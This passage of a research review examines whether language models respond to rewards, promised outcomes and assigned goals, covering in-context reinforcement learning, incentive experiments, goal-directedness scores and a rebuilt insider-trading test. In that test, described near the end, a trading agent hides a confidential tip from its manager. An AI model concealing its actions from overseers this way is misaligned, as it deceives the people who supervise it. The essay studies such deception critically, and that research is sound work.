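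The 10% figure is surprisingly low, because if the rewards had no effect and scores never tied, true rewards would score best of the three at least a third of the time by chance, or in about 49 of the 147 pairs. Unless true rewards made the models worse, ties must have been common. The experiment counts a tie as insensitivity to reward, but a tie can also occur because every version passed all the tests. The results are therefore good evidence that models often don't need correct rewards to improve on these problems, but weaker evidence that they ignore rewards.

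### Replaying what the prompt shows

Kwon and colleagues next measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B reproduced programs from its record of ten attempts, counting programs with the same structure as matches. When the model saw only the problem, 16.3% of its programs matched one of the ten. Showing it the attempts without rewards raised this to 34.3%.

They also tracked the best and the worst attempt in each record, which I will call τ*, and calculated how much the presence of τ* in the record M increased its own probability:

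Δ(τ*) = log π_θ(τ* | q, M) − log π_θ(τ* | q, M without τ*)

They averaged this over the program's tokens. A value of 0.416 means seeing the program made each token about 1.5 times as likely on average.

| Prompt | Worst attempt: Δ | Worst attempt: replayed | Best attempt: Δ | Best attempt: replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | – | 0.7% | – | 1.1% |
| Attempts, no rewards | 0.416 | 3.1% | 0.162 | 1.8% |
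| Attempts, true rewards | 0.360 | 2.5% | 0.173 | 3.0% |
| Attempts, τ*'s reward flipped | 0.474 | 3.0% | 0.145 | 1.6% |

True rewards made the model less likely to repeat the worst attempt and more likely to repeat the best, and flipping the reward reversed both shifts. The model therefore responded to rewards in the right direction, but Kwon and colleagues stress that the response was weak. They estimate that reward has about 14% of the effect of exposure, because flipping the worst attempt's reward raised Δ by 0.058 from its value without rewards, compared with 0.416 for exposure.

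The percentage depends on which conditions are compared. Flipping the true reward changes Δ by 0.114, or 27% of the exposure effect. For the best attempt, reward affected actual replay more than exposure did. Exposure raised the replay rate from 1.1% to 1.8%, and adding the true reward raised it to 3.0%. These rates are low and probably noisy. For the best attempt with its reward flipped, the paper reports 1.6% in one table and 2.4% in another.

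An attempt's position in the record had a much larger effect. When Kwon and colleagues moved the best attempt to the end, the model replayed it 13.2% of the time. Moving the worst attempt to the end raised its replay rate only from 2.5% to 3.2%. A model that copied the latest attempt would have copied both, so this model must have been responding to the reward, the quality of the program, or both. Repeating the test without rewards would help distinguish these explanations.

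The strongest evidence of imitation comes from efforts to discourage it. When Kwon and colleagues gave every attempt a reward of zero, the share of programs that matched the record fell only from 30.5% to about 27%. An instruction to try a different direction left it at about 30%. Replacing the attempts with written reflections on what had gone wrong reduced it to about 12%, below the rate for a model that sees only the problem. Seeing the raw attempts therefore seems to make the model more likely to repeat them, even when the prompt gives it reasons to do something else.

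### Shuffled and corrupted attempts

Models may mainly imitate the attempts in the record. To test which features of an attempt they imitate, Kwon and colleagues damaged the attempts in several ways and measured Qwen-3.5-9B's average reward.

| Record in the prompt | MBPP | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts at the task | 0.250 | −32.5 |
| Attempts from a full run with rewards | 0.245 | −42.2 |
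| The same, with the middle parts shuffled | 0.243 | −38.6 |
| The same, with segments of two attempts interleaved | 0.251 | −39.7 |
| The same, with a token inserted that breaks the program | 0.242 | not run |
| Attempts at a different task | 0.122 | −43.0 |
| Random code tokens or valid actions | 0.102 | −68.2 |

ScienceWorld's averages are negative because an agent can lose 100 points for a serious mistake. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model relies on an attempt's surface form and relevance to the task, not on whether its content is correct.

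The MBPP results support part of this conclusion. Programs that no longer ran were as useful as intact ones, while programs for a different problem halved the score. But the damaged programs still contained much relevant content. One example interleaves two solutions for calculating Bell numbers, a sequence from combinatorics. Its comments and most of its key formulas are intact, so a competent programmer could repair it, and a model might too. A stricter test would use tidy programs that run but use a plausible, incorrect method for the same problem.

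The ScienceWorld results are harder to interpret. The intact record from a full run scored −42.2, about the same as attempts at a different task. If that record gave the model no useful information about the task, shuffling it could not have removed any.

### The parallel with labels

Kwon and colleagues argue that in-context reinforcement learning is ordinary in-context learning with a reward attached. They base this on a result from Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. In ordinary in-context learning, the prompt might contain 16 film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review for the model to classify. Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels with random ones across 26 datasets and tested six models, including GPT-3, with two prediction methods each. Performance usually fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points.

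Other features of the examples mattered more. Accuracy fell substantially when the example texts came from an unrelated source, and the models gained little or nothing from examples that didn't pair each text with a label. Using labels from the right set also mattered for some methods. Min and colleagues suggest that the models could already recognise a positive review, and that the examples mainly showed them which task to perform.

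Rewards could work in a similar way. Seeing several programs for a problem may remind the model of useful approaches, whatever their scores. But labels do sometimes matter. When every label was wrong, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification tasks. Min and colleagues also cite a later study by Junyeob Kim and others, which found that reversing the labels substantially reduced accuracy.

### Rewards a model can check for itself

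A model has little need for labels if it can already recognise a positive review, or for scores if it can judge a program itself. If the prompt gives a correct program a score of zero, the model may reasonably rely on its own judgement of the program instead of the score.

To see how much difference this could make, suppose that scores are right nine times out of ten. An ideal reader who is 99% sure that a program is correct should still be about 92% sure after seeing a failing score. An ideal reader who can't judge the program and starts at 50% should fall to 10%. Both use the score properly, but only the second is likely to change what it does next.

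Flipping the rewards means different things in different tasks. The programming prompt describes the rewards as success rates on unit tests, so flipping them makes the prompt false but doesn't change the goal of writing a correct program. If the goal is arbitrary and only the rewards reveal it, flipping them specifies a different goal. This is a proper mechanism change, so an agent should then do the opposite of what it did before, and ignoring the change would be a clear failure to adapt.

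Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish a model that fails to read rewards from one that reads them but relies on its own judgement. The replay results suggest that good judgement is not the whole explanation. Showing the model its worst attempt made it more likely to repeat that attempt, and the true low reward did little to prevent this. If the model could recognise the program as bad, both its own judgement and the reward should have led it to avoid repeating it. Qwen-3.5-9B may have judged the program correct because it had written it, but then its judgement was a poor reason to discount the reward.

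Reinforcement learning that updates a model's weights offers a loose parallel. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that models already good at a kind of task can tolerate random rewards, while weaker models need accurate ones.

The way the prompt presents the reward also matters. Kwon and colleagues' programming prompt doesn't instruct the model to seek a higher score. Their ScienceWorld prompt does instruct it to imitate high-scoring attempts, but flipping the numerical rewards still made no clear difference. When they replaced the numbers with words such as "failure" and "partial success", the model did worse with flipped rewards than with true ones. Its insensitivity to flipped numerical rewards may therefore come at least partly from difficulty interpreting bare numbers.

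### When reward is the only guide

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a task in which the model cannot check the reward. The model classified requests, such as questions to a bank, and was told only whether each answer was correct. In one version, the categories had meaningless names like "label5", so the model could not know in advance which name went with which kind of request. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on one dataset rose from 0.8% to 27.6% with rewards, while the models did not improve without them.

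With ordinary category names, removing or inverting the rewards also eliminated nearly all of the improvement. The rewards had a different role than in Kwon and colleagues' work, which could explain why the results appear to conflict. Monea and colleagues' program worked best when it used the rewards to filter the prompt, keeping correct answers and deleting wrong ones. The model then only had to imitate the correct answers. When the program kept the wrong answers too, the simplest version of the method did not learn effectively. So a system that combines a model with a filter can learn from rewards even if the model itself makes little use of them.

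Song and colleagues also designed a task that the model could not solve from its existing knowledge. They gave GPT-4.1 mini the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and asked it to write the abstracts. The reward was ROUGE-recall, which measures how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the attempt. The best of 1,024 independent attempts averaged 0.44, and Reflexion reached 0.46. With rewards in the prompt, the score rose to 0.59 over 200 attempts.

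This is their best evidence that the model learned from reward, because it could not have recognised the right wording by itself. But the measure does not penalise extra words, so longer abstracts will tend to score higher, and Song and colleagues report no control for length. If the model wrote longer abstracts because they had scored higher, it was still adapting to the reward. But abstracts might also grow longer as the model combined phrases from a growing record, regardless of reward. Running the same task with missing and flipped rewards would distinguish these cases.

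A simpler experiment could also keep the examples the same and change only their scores. Suppose the model has to write slogans for an unknown judge, and the prompt contains ten slogans with scores. The judge prefers long words in one version and short words in the other, and both sets of scores are truthful. A model that uses the scores will write different slogans in the two versions, while one that imitates the examples will write similar slogans in both. A third version without scores would show what the model writes by default. None of these papers reports such a test.

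Kwon and colleagues tested open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and the proprietary models GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They note that models above 100 billion parameters remain untested. A larger model might make better use of rewards, but it would probably also be better at judging programs, so it could be more or less sensitive to flipped scores. The programming tasks are also unusually simple reinforcement learning problems, because each attempt is a single action and the model never has to work out which of many steps earned the reward.

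### Training models to learn across attempts

Pretraining may give a model little practice at learning from its own failures, since most text doesn't consist of repeated attempts with scores. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained this ability directly in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. Their method, ORBIT, gives a model three episodes of the same puzzle and keeps the full record in the prompt. The training reward is the number of episodes in which the model succeeds, so an early failure lowers the total less if it yields information that helps later.

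They trained Qwen3-8B on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, and tested it on two other games. In Maze, the player sees only its immediate surroundings. In Mastermind, it has three guesses per episode to find a hidden sequence and receives feedback on each guess. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same five games with rewards for success in single episodes. The table shows how often each version succeeded in the third episode.

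| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 27% |
| Single episodes | 45% | 21% |
| Three linked episodes | 55% | 59% |

Mastermind provides the clearer result. Only the copy trained on linked episodes did well at it, though both trained copies had practised Wordle, which also requires the player to deduce a hidden sequence from feedback and could have taught some transferable skill. That copy's success rate also rose from one episode to the next in both games, while the other copy's levelled off or fell.

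Linked training made less difference to exploration. After failing the first episode of Maze, the model visited an average of 4.69 new positions in the second if it was trained on linked episodes, 4.11 if it was trained on single episodes, and 1.64 if it was untrained. Most of the increase therefore came from reinforcement learning in general.

Two other projects report similar benefits. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) combined training across episodes with written reflections, and outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning by 11% on Sokoban and 14% on Minesweeper, both puzzles, and by 19% on a simulated shopping site. In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained agents for multiplayer games and found that the agents could adapt to opponents they had not met before.

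These results show that training can improve a model's use of its record, but not that the model learned to use reward. Lin and colleagues ran no tests with flipped or missing rewards, and the record in their games also contains the maze walls and the feedback on each guess, which are much more informative than a note that the episode failed. Learn2Play Bench does not answer the question either, because its comparison removed the whole record of earlier play, including the scores.

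Training for in-context learning can also have the opposite effect, making a model less sensitive to labels. Min and colleagues tested MetaICL, a model trained to learn from labelled examples across many datasets. Random labels lowered its performance by only 0.1 to 0.9 points, less than for the other models they tested. They suggest that the training made it rely on simple features such as format. The result likely differs from ORBIT's because MetaICL could often infer the right answer without the labels, whereas Lin and colleagues' model could learn where the walls were only from the record.

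If that is right, training a model to use reward requires tasks it can't solve without reward. Song and colleagues describe an early example, in which Michael Laskin and others trained a network on many bandit tasks. The network then learned new bandit tasks whose best options were the opposite of those in training, so repeating the choices that had worked before would have failed.

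## Prompt pairs that differ only in the promised outcome or in one sentence

An experimenter can write two prompts that differ only in the outcome they promise for work the model has yet to do. A numerical reward in the prompt, by contrast, scores an attempt the model has already made. A model that prefers one of the promised outcomes, and believes the promise, has a reason to work harder when offered that outcome. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) used this design to test whether the preferences models express in choices also motivate their work.

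### Ranking outcomes and offering them as prizes

Zhou and Ackerman first had to find out what each model prefers. They asked seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, to choose between pairs of outcomes. In three sets of outcomes, some number of lives would be saved among the followers of a religion, the people of a country or the members of an animal species. The fourth set consisted of political policies. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a standard way of turning such choices into a scale. It gives each outcome i an average utility μ_i and a spread σ_i, so that

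P(i over j) = Φ((μ_i − μ_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The further apart two outcomes are on the scale, the more consistently the model should choose the higher one.

To check the scales, Zhou and Ackerman fitted them without 5% of the pairs, then predicted the models' choices in those pairs. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% of the time for every model and set of outcomes. Some choices were easy to predict because the models almost always preferred saving more members of the same group to saving fewer. Accuracy was still 92.1% for policies, which have no numbers to compare.

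Some of the preferences are disturbing. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, the models rated people from sub-Saharan Africa as much more valuable than people from Western Europe. Developers presumably didn't intend this, and it would be more worrying if it also affected the models' behavior outside such questionnaires.

Zhou and Ackerman then paired outcomes from the top third of a model's ranking with outcomes from the bottom third. For GPT-5.4 mini, a pair could be saving 60 giant pandas (utility +1.70) and saving one cockroach (−2.21). In both prompts, the model is entering an essay competition whose judges will see only the essays. If the judges pick its essay as the best, a sponsor will pay to save the 60 pandas in one version and the cockroach in the other. The prompts are otherwise identical, including the essay topic and an instruction not to mention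 the competition.

The other tasks were writing abstracts for grant proposals, writing reports on technical incidents (postmortems), and translating Chinese into English. Three smaller models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI compared the two texts in each of the 8,400 pairs without seeing the promises. They read each pair in both orders, and the majority verdict decided the winner.

Among the pairs with a winner, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable advantage for the preferred outcome in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

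Finding zero positive results in 28 combinations is weaker evidence than it sounds. Each combination had about 138 pairs with a winner, and the correction for 28 comparisons was strict, so the preferred outcome had to win about 64% of those pairs to count as a positive result. The overall interval is more informative because it makes an average win rate above 54% unlikely.

### The positive controls

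A null result might only mean that the judges can't tell good work from bad, or that nothing in the prompt affects the quality of the work. Zhou and Ackerman therefore included positive controls, conditions meant to change quality on the same tasks.

In the effort control, both prompts promised the same good outcome, a healthcare intervention at a children's hospital, but one also urged the model to do well because the competition was important. In the role control, one prompt ended by calling the model "world-class" at the task, and the other by calling it "skilled". In the harm control, one prompt promised something that developers have probably trained models to oppose, and the other described a competition with no sponsor. The table gives the win rate of the first-named prompt in each comparison.

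| Comparison | Overall (95% interval) | Essays | Abstracts | Postmortems | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Exhortation or none | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% |
| Harmful outcome or none | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |

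The exhortation improved quality in 25 of the 28 combinations, and the role cue did so in 10. The models could therefore write better than they did by default, and the judges could detect the improvement. With even a fifth of the exhortation's effect, the preferred outcome would have won about 55% of the time, which is above the interval.

The exhortation tells the model directly to do good work, whereas a promise works only if the model connects the quality of its work to an outcome it prefers. The harm control shows that the models were not simply skipping the promise, because harmful outcomes placed in the same part of the prompt as the preferred ones changed the quality of the text.

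But the models may have reacted to the harmful words alone, without considering what would happen if they won. A pair of prompts modeled on the test for a terminal arrow could check this. In one, the sponsor will fund the harmful cause if the model wins, and in the other, the sponsor has already funded it regardless of who wins. A model that writes worse to avoid causing harm should do so only with the first prompt. If it writes equally badly with both, the wording is responsible.

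### What the null result leaves open

The models may not have believed the promise. Saving 60 pandas in return for a good essay is an unusual offer, and Zhou and Ackerman did not measure whether the models thought the sponsor was real. The harm control does not settle this, because a model might put less effort into work for a harmful cause even if it thought the scenario was fictional. Asking the model what it believed would help a little. A better experiment would use small real donations and let the model look up earlier payments before it starts work.

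Another possibility is that the models already do their best for any prize. Writing a better essay takes a model very little effort, and saving a cockroach is still mildly good, so a model might try its hardest even for that. Zhou and Ackerman tested for this ceiling by comparing essays and other texts written for preferred outcomes with those from the hospital prompt without an exhortation. The texts for preferred outcomes won only 48.6% of the time. Texts written with the exhortation easily beat the same baseline, so the models could have done better for the preferred outcomes.

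This argument assumes that a model trying its hardest would produce what the exhortation produces. The exhortation lengthened essays by an average of 17 words and postmortems by 66, and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. A model might already be writing what it considers the best essay and add length only when the prompt seems to call for it. Length probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since the exhortation also improved features such as the fluency of translations.

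Some low-ranked policies allow a test whose result can't be explained by a ceiling on essay quality, because a model can always write a worse essay. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, ranked a nationwide abortion ban lowest of all. If it would rather the ban did not happen, it should write a poor essay when winning would bring the ban about. But wider differences in utility did not reliably produce higher win rates for policies or for any other set.

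The pairs with the largest differences in utility may show an effect. When Zhou and Ackerman divided the pairs into ten groups by this difference, the group with the largest differences had the highest win rate, 57.3%. If each group had about 390 pairs with a winner, chance would produce a result that far from 50% in a given group about once in 250 tries, and in at least one of the ten groups about once in 25. The win rate did not rise steadily across the other groups, so the result may well be a fluke, but repeating the experiment with only the most extreme pairs would take little compute.

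Quality may also be too coarse a measure. The judges declared a tie in 54% of the pairs, so they could have missed small improvements. Zhou and Ackerman also found no effect on tasks with objective answers. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the models solved 57.7% of problems for preferred outcomes, 59.5% for dispreferred ones and 57.3% with no incentive. But passing or failing a program's tests is not a sensitive measure of effort.

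Experiments that measure other behaviour have had mixed results. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that the recipient of a donation affected how long models persisted in the task leading to it. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five frontier models. All five gave donation advice in line with their preferences and refused more often to recommend donations to recipients they liked less. On a question-answering test, two models were slightly more accurate when the work concerned an entity they preferred, one was less accurate, and two showed no difference. The study found no effect on complex agentic tasks.

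A model's preferences therefore seem to affect its advice more reliably than they affect the quality of its work. This would make sense if the questionnaires mainly measured how a model answers questions about which outcome is better, since giving advice is similar to answering such questions. But questionnaire answers are an imperfect guide even to a model's choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to questionnaire answers to predict what models would do in the final round of economic games. The predictions often differed from the outcomes, most consistently in how much money the model itself earned.

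Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in choices are not evidence of motivation in other settings. Their results support this for the kinds of writing and prizes they tested. They did not test the latest frontier models because of the cost.

### One sentence in the model's own reasoning

The exhortation prompt is longer than the prompt it is compared with, and Zhou and Ackerman did not include a version with an equally long but irrelevant addition. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included such a control. It studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, in a maze where the model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step the model saw the whole maze, reasoned in writing, and moved left, right, up or down.

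Okcu and colleagues stopped the model partway through its reasoning and made it answer at once, which gave them the probability of each move at that point. They did this at 240 points, adding one of three sentences to the model's reasoning each time:

- The opposing sentence claimed that a second look at the grid had shown the runner-up to be the correct move.
- The neutral sentence had a similar form but named no move.
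- The supporting sentence claimed that the model's current favourite was correct.

The opposing sentence usually changed the answer. The table covers the 201 cases in which the runner-up differed from the model's eventual move in the original run.

| Probability of the model's eventual move before the insertion | Switched to the asserted move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
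| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

The content of the added sentence mattered much more than the interruption. The neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time, while the supporting sentence raised the average probability of the preferred move from 0.757 to 0.989.

Nothing in the maze had changed, so an agent that chose moves by their consequences had no new reason to switch. But the sentence appeared in the model's own reasoning, as if the model had already rechecked the grid, and it is often sensible to trust one's own recent work. The model also had to answer immediately, so it could not check the claim. A fairer test of gullibility would let the model continue reasoning before it moved.

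The neutral sentence doesn't show whether the model accepted the claim or merely became more likely to produce a word it had just read. To separate these explanations, the control would have to name the runner-up without recommending it, for example by saying that the model has not yet considered moving up. A sentence saying that up is the wrong move would be a stricter control, because a model that moved up after reading it would be copying the word despite the sentence's meaning.

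In another experiment, Okcu and colleagues gave the model the maze from one decision and part of its reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. On average, the model assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that the reasoning had led to, depending on how much of the reasoning they included, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made in the maze shown. Telling the model to ignore the mismatched reasoning made little difference. Written reasoning can therefore affect a model's choice more than the description of its environment does.

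### Obedience to wording

These insertions went into the model's reasoning, but every edit to a task prompt carries the same risk, because it changes the wording as well as the facts. The model may follow a cue instead of working out what has changed, as in the example of the swapped levers.

A cue can change a model's behaviour without giving an instruction or mentioning a change. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose between ordinary and premium products after reading a short cue. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal purchase more than tripled how often they chose the premium product. Saying that the buyer would pay with a gift card instead of from a checking account increased it by 36%. Human shoppers are also sensitive to such cues, so this sensitivity doesn't rule out agency, but it does mean that a change in behaviour after a prompt edit is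 weak evidence that the model worked out the consequences.

Adding a neutral sentence of similar length controls for the effect of extra text, but not for what the text suggests. To control for suggestion, the experimenter can use the same sentence in situations where it should lead to different actions. In Okcu and colleagues' maze, the sentence could be "The door is now unlocked". The agent should then skip a side passage that leads only to the key and go straight to the door, but if the key lies on the way to the door, its next move should stay the same. A model that treats the sentence as a cue to do something different will make the wrong move in the second case.

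Zhou and Ackerman's outcome pairs largely avoid this confound because neither promise asks for better work. If the preferred outcome had reliably led to better writing, that would have been hard to explain as obedience. Only the exhortation and the role cue improved quality, and the wording of both implied that the work should be good. We would expect these results from a model that follows cues about how well to write and gives the prize little weight.

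The same confound affects prompts that assign a different goal, since a new goal also comes with new wording.

### Inability and unused ability

A model may fail to respond to a promise or a changed rule because it can't work out what to do, or because it doesn't use an ability it has. Okcu and colleagues found three decisions in which the model walked into a wall, although it correctly said that direction was blocked when they asked it separately. These three cases only illustrate the second explanation, and asking about the wall may have prompted the model to look more closely than it did when choosing a move.

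Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, developed a way to measure the difference. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". For a model with policy π and capabilities c, on a task with return R,

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_best with c] − E[R_random])

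The score is the model's improvement over random choice divided by the improvement it would achieve if it fully used its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use, and a score of 0 means the model does no better than chance. A model with poor abilities can still score 1, so the score differs from ordinary task performance.

In one task, the model gets three, four or five blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has random noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. With one reading each, a 9 cm block appears shorter than an 8 cm block about 20% of the time. If the model averages nine readings of each block, the chance of this falls below 1%.

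Everitt and colleagues tested how well a model can measure by having it estimate the height of one block in a separate task. They then simulated a builder that makes measurement errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks with the highest estimates. For example, with blocks 9, 8 and 6 cm high, a tower of two random blocks averages about 15.3 cm. If the simulated builder's towers average 16.8 cm and the model's real towers average 16.3 cm, they beat the random average by about 1.5 cm and 1.0 cm respectively, so the model's goal-directedness is about 1.0/1.5, or two thirds.

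Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, so close to 1 that it was unclear whether they fell short of it.

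In another task, the model was given the heights in advance and had to plan and build two towers of nearly equal height despite random disruptions. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high goal-directedness scores, so their errors mostly reflected limited ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built a specified pair of towers almost perfectly but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan. Their lower goal-directedness scores indicate that they did not use their full ability.

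A long record of earlier steps might also have made the larger task harder. Everitt and colleagues tested this by having Google's models do the subtasks one after another without clearing the context. The models generally did better than when they organised the work themselves, so the length of the context was not the main problem. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, much as encouragement improved the essays in Zhou and Ackerman's study, but the towers stayed well below what its measuring ability allowed.

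The scores depend on how much effort the model puts into the subtasks. In one height estimation run, Gemini 1.5 Flash took only three readings, though the prompt set no limit. If a model is equally careless in both settings, the test will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. A low score could also result from training the model to finish quickly and keep its answers short. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such background goals could conflict with measuring blocks precisely.

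The evidence on newer models is less direct. Everitt and colleagues tried reasoning models but could not evaluate them systematically, because the models often invented the environment's replies. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 74.7 for correctness and grounding but 58.1 for completing everything the task required. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.0 and 34.9 on the same measures. Both scored only about 62 for gathering the necessary evidence, a weakness similar to the earlier models' tendency to take too few measurements. But these scores don't compare each model's performance on the whole task with its ability on the separate parts, so they can't show whether the models were unable to finish the work or could have finished but stopped early.

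Other tests measure something different under a similar name. *Just Do It!?* (2025) found that agents operating a computer, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, showed "blind goal-directedness" in 80.8% of cases on average, pursuing a task even when it was unsafe or impossible. An agent can pursue a task this way while using its abilities poorly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent in a grid world responded to the difficulty of its task and mostly ignored irrelevant changes to the grid, but objects that looked like goals could still bias its behaviour.

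The block tasks could provide the finer measure of effort that Zhou and Ackerman's experiment lacked. An experimenter could promise 60 pandas or one cockroach for the tallest tower, and count how many measurements the model takes before building. Extra measurements are useful and easy to count, and neither promise mentions them. A third prompt could state that each measurement uses up part of a budget, to check that the count changes in response to an incentive the model does act on. If the model measured less under the budget but equally often for both prizes, disbelief or indifference to the prize would be a better explanation than an insensitive test.

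## Swapping the assigned goal or character

An experimenter can change an agent's goal by writing a different one into its prompt. If the agent's actions then suit the new goal, the network and its prompt have together produced adaptive behaviour. Whose goal it is remains less clear, because the experimenter chose it and the prompt assigned it to a character. Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that such behaviour does not show that the model has an objective of its own.

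### A trader with an assigned objective

Shkolnikov's main experiments rebuild a 2023 test in which Jérémy Scheurer and others gave GPT-4 the role of a stock trader. An automated trading system called Alpha receives a confidential tip about a merger, buys the stock and makes a profit. Its manager, Amy, then asks whether it had inside information. The prompt already contains the tip and the trade, so the model decides only whether to admit receiving the tip.

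Shkolnikov tested two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The experiments measured the probability of each answer before the software sampled one. If D is the concealing answer and T the truthful one, the preference for concealment is

q_D = P(D) / (P(D) + P(T))

Sampled answers would have been less reliable. In a separate test about an equipment log, models sometimes gave a false answer despite assigning the true one a higher probability. Shkolnikov also phrased the questions about the tip in two ways, so that answering "Yes" meant admitting the tip in some questions and concealing it in others.

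One comparison varied whether Amy already knew about the tip. When she didn't, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen, even though the answer had no effect on the profit. These differences depended heavily on phrasing. They were 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when "Yes" admitted the tip, but only 8 points and 1 point when "No" did. A follow-up experiment could not establish that the models were responding to what the report would lead Amy to believe.

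Another comparison added the sentence "Your objective is to maximise quarterly returns." In one version, Alpha would lose its gains if it admitted the tip, and in the other, if it concealed the tip. The table shows by how many points the added sentence raised the preference for concealment when answering "Yes" meant admitting the tip.

| Model | Concealment keeps the gains | Concealment forfeits the gains |
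|---|---|---|
| Gemma | +12 | +3 |
| Qwen | +9 | +4 |

A system pursuing returns should conceal less when concealment reduces returns, but the sentence stating the objective increased concealment in both versions. Shkolnikov concludes that the sentence's effect did not match its stated objective.

The results are also consistent with the objective having a weaker effect. Suppose the sentence makes Alpha sound like a trader who would hide a tip, which adds c points in both versions, and also makes the model respond to the payoff, which adds g points when concealment raises the payoff and subtracts g when concealment lowers it. For Gemma, c + g = 12 and c − g = 3, so c is 7.5 and g is 4.5. For Qwen, c is 6.5 and g is 2.5. The association with a type of character would then have the larger influence, but the objective would still have some. Neither interpretation is secure, because the models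 did poorly on checks of whether they understood which answer would cost Alpha its gains. Shkolnikov therefore treats the comparison as exploratory.

A third experiment told the model that Alpha was fictional, that Alpha's gains did not go to the model, and that the model would be scored separately. The score shifted the preference by about 6 points for Gemma and 11 for Qwen, compared with 1 and 3 for Alpha's gains. This result is also exploratory, and a point of score is hard to compare with a fictional profit. The prompt also supplied the score as an objective, and a participant who wants a high score is arguably a second character. The experiment therefore compares two assigned goals and may not measure any goal of the network's own.

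The last experiment tested whether a model given a motive for concealment would devise the tactic itself. One prompt told Alpha to preserve its gains and explained that naming the source would forfeit them. A second prompt also told it to attribute the trade to public analysis. This added instruction raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. When the models reasoned first, and Shkolnikov cut the reasoning off before it revealed an answer, the gaps were 36 and 29 points. Telling the models to conceal was more effective than only giving them a reason to, but they may still have derived the tactic some of the time.

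### Where the objective comes from

Shkolnikov defines agency as behaviour driven by the system's own objective. Training and the prompt determine a model's response, apart from random sampling, which supplies no objective. If an objective in the prompt explains the model's behaviour, that behaviour is no reason to assume a second objective inside the model.

The argument is persuasive for goals in the prompt but less so for goals acquired in training, which Shkolnikov also treats as externally supplied. A disposition stored in the weights is present under every prompt and can matter long after training ends. Similarly, an animal's hunger is its own even though evolution supplied it. Shkolnikov counts bacteria and Venus flytraps as agents because their environment does not fully specify their internal state, but a prompt does not specify a network's weights either.

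The causal definition of agency doesn't depend on where a goal came from. A taxi driver gets the destination from the passenger but still has to find another route when a road is closed. A language model could likewise adapt while pursuing a goal it was given, so showing that the prompt supplied the goal doesn't show that the model fails to adapt.

### Simulators and role-play

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a character that its prompt and conversation suggest. The paper combines this with the idea of a simulator, which it credits to janus, a forum writer who proposed it in 2022. On this view, the network is a general rule for continuing text, and characters, or "simulacra", are what the rule produces from a particular prompt. The network can write both a burglar and the detective chasing him without having either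 one's aims, just as the laws of physics govern both without having aims.

Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot to an improviser because it doesn't settle on one character in advance. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions, in which a person asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, and then asks what the object was. If the person regenerates that last answer, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. A chatbot that had chosen an object at the start would name the same one each time.

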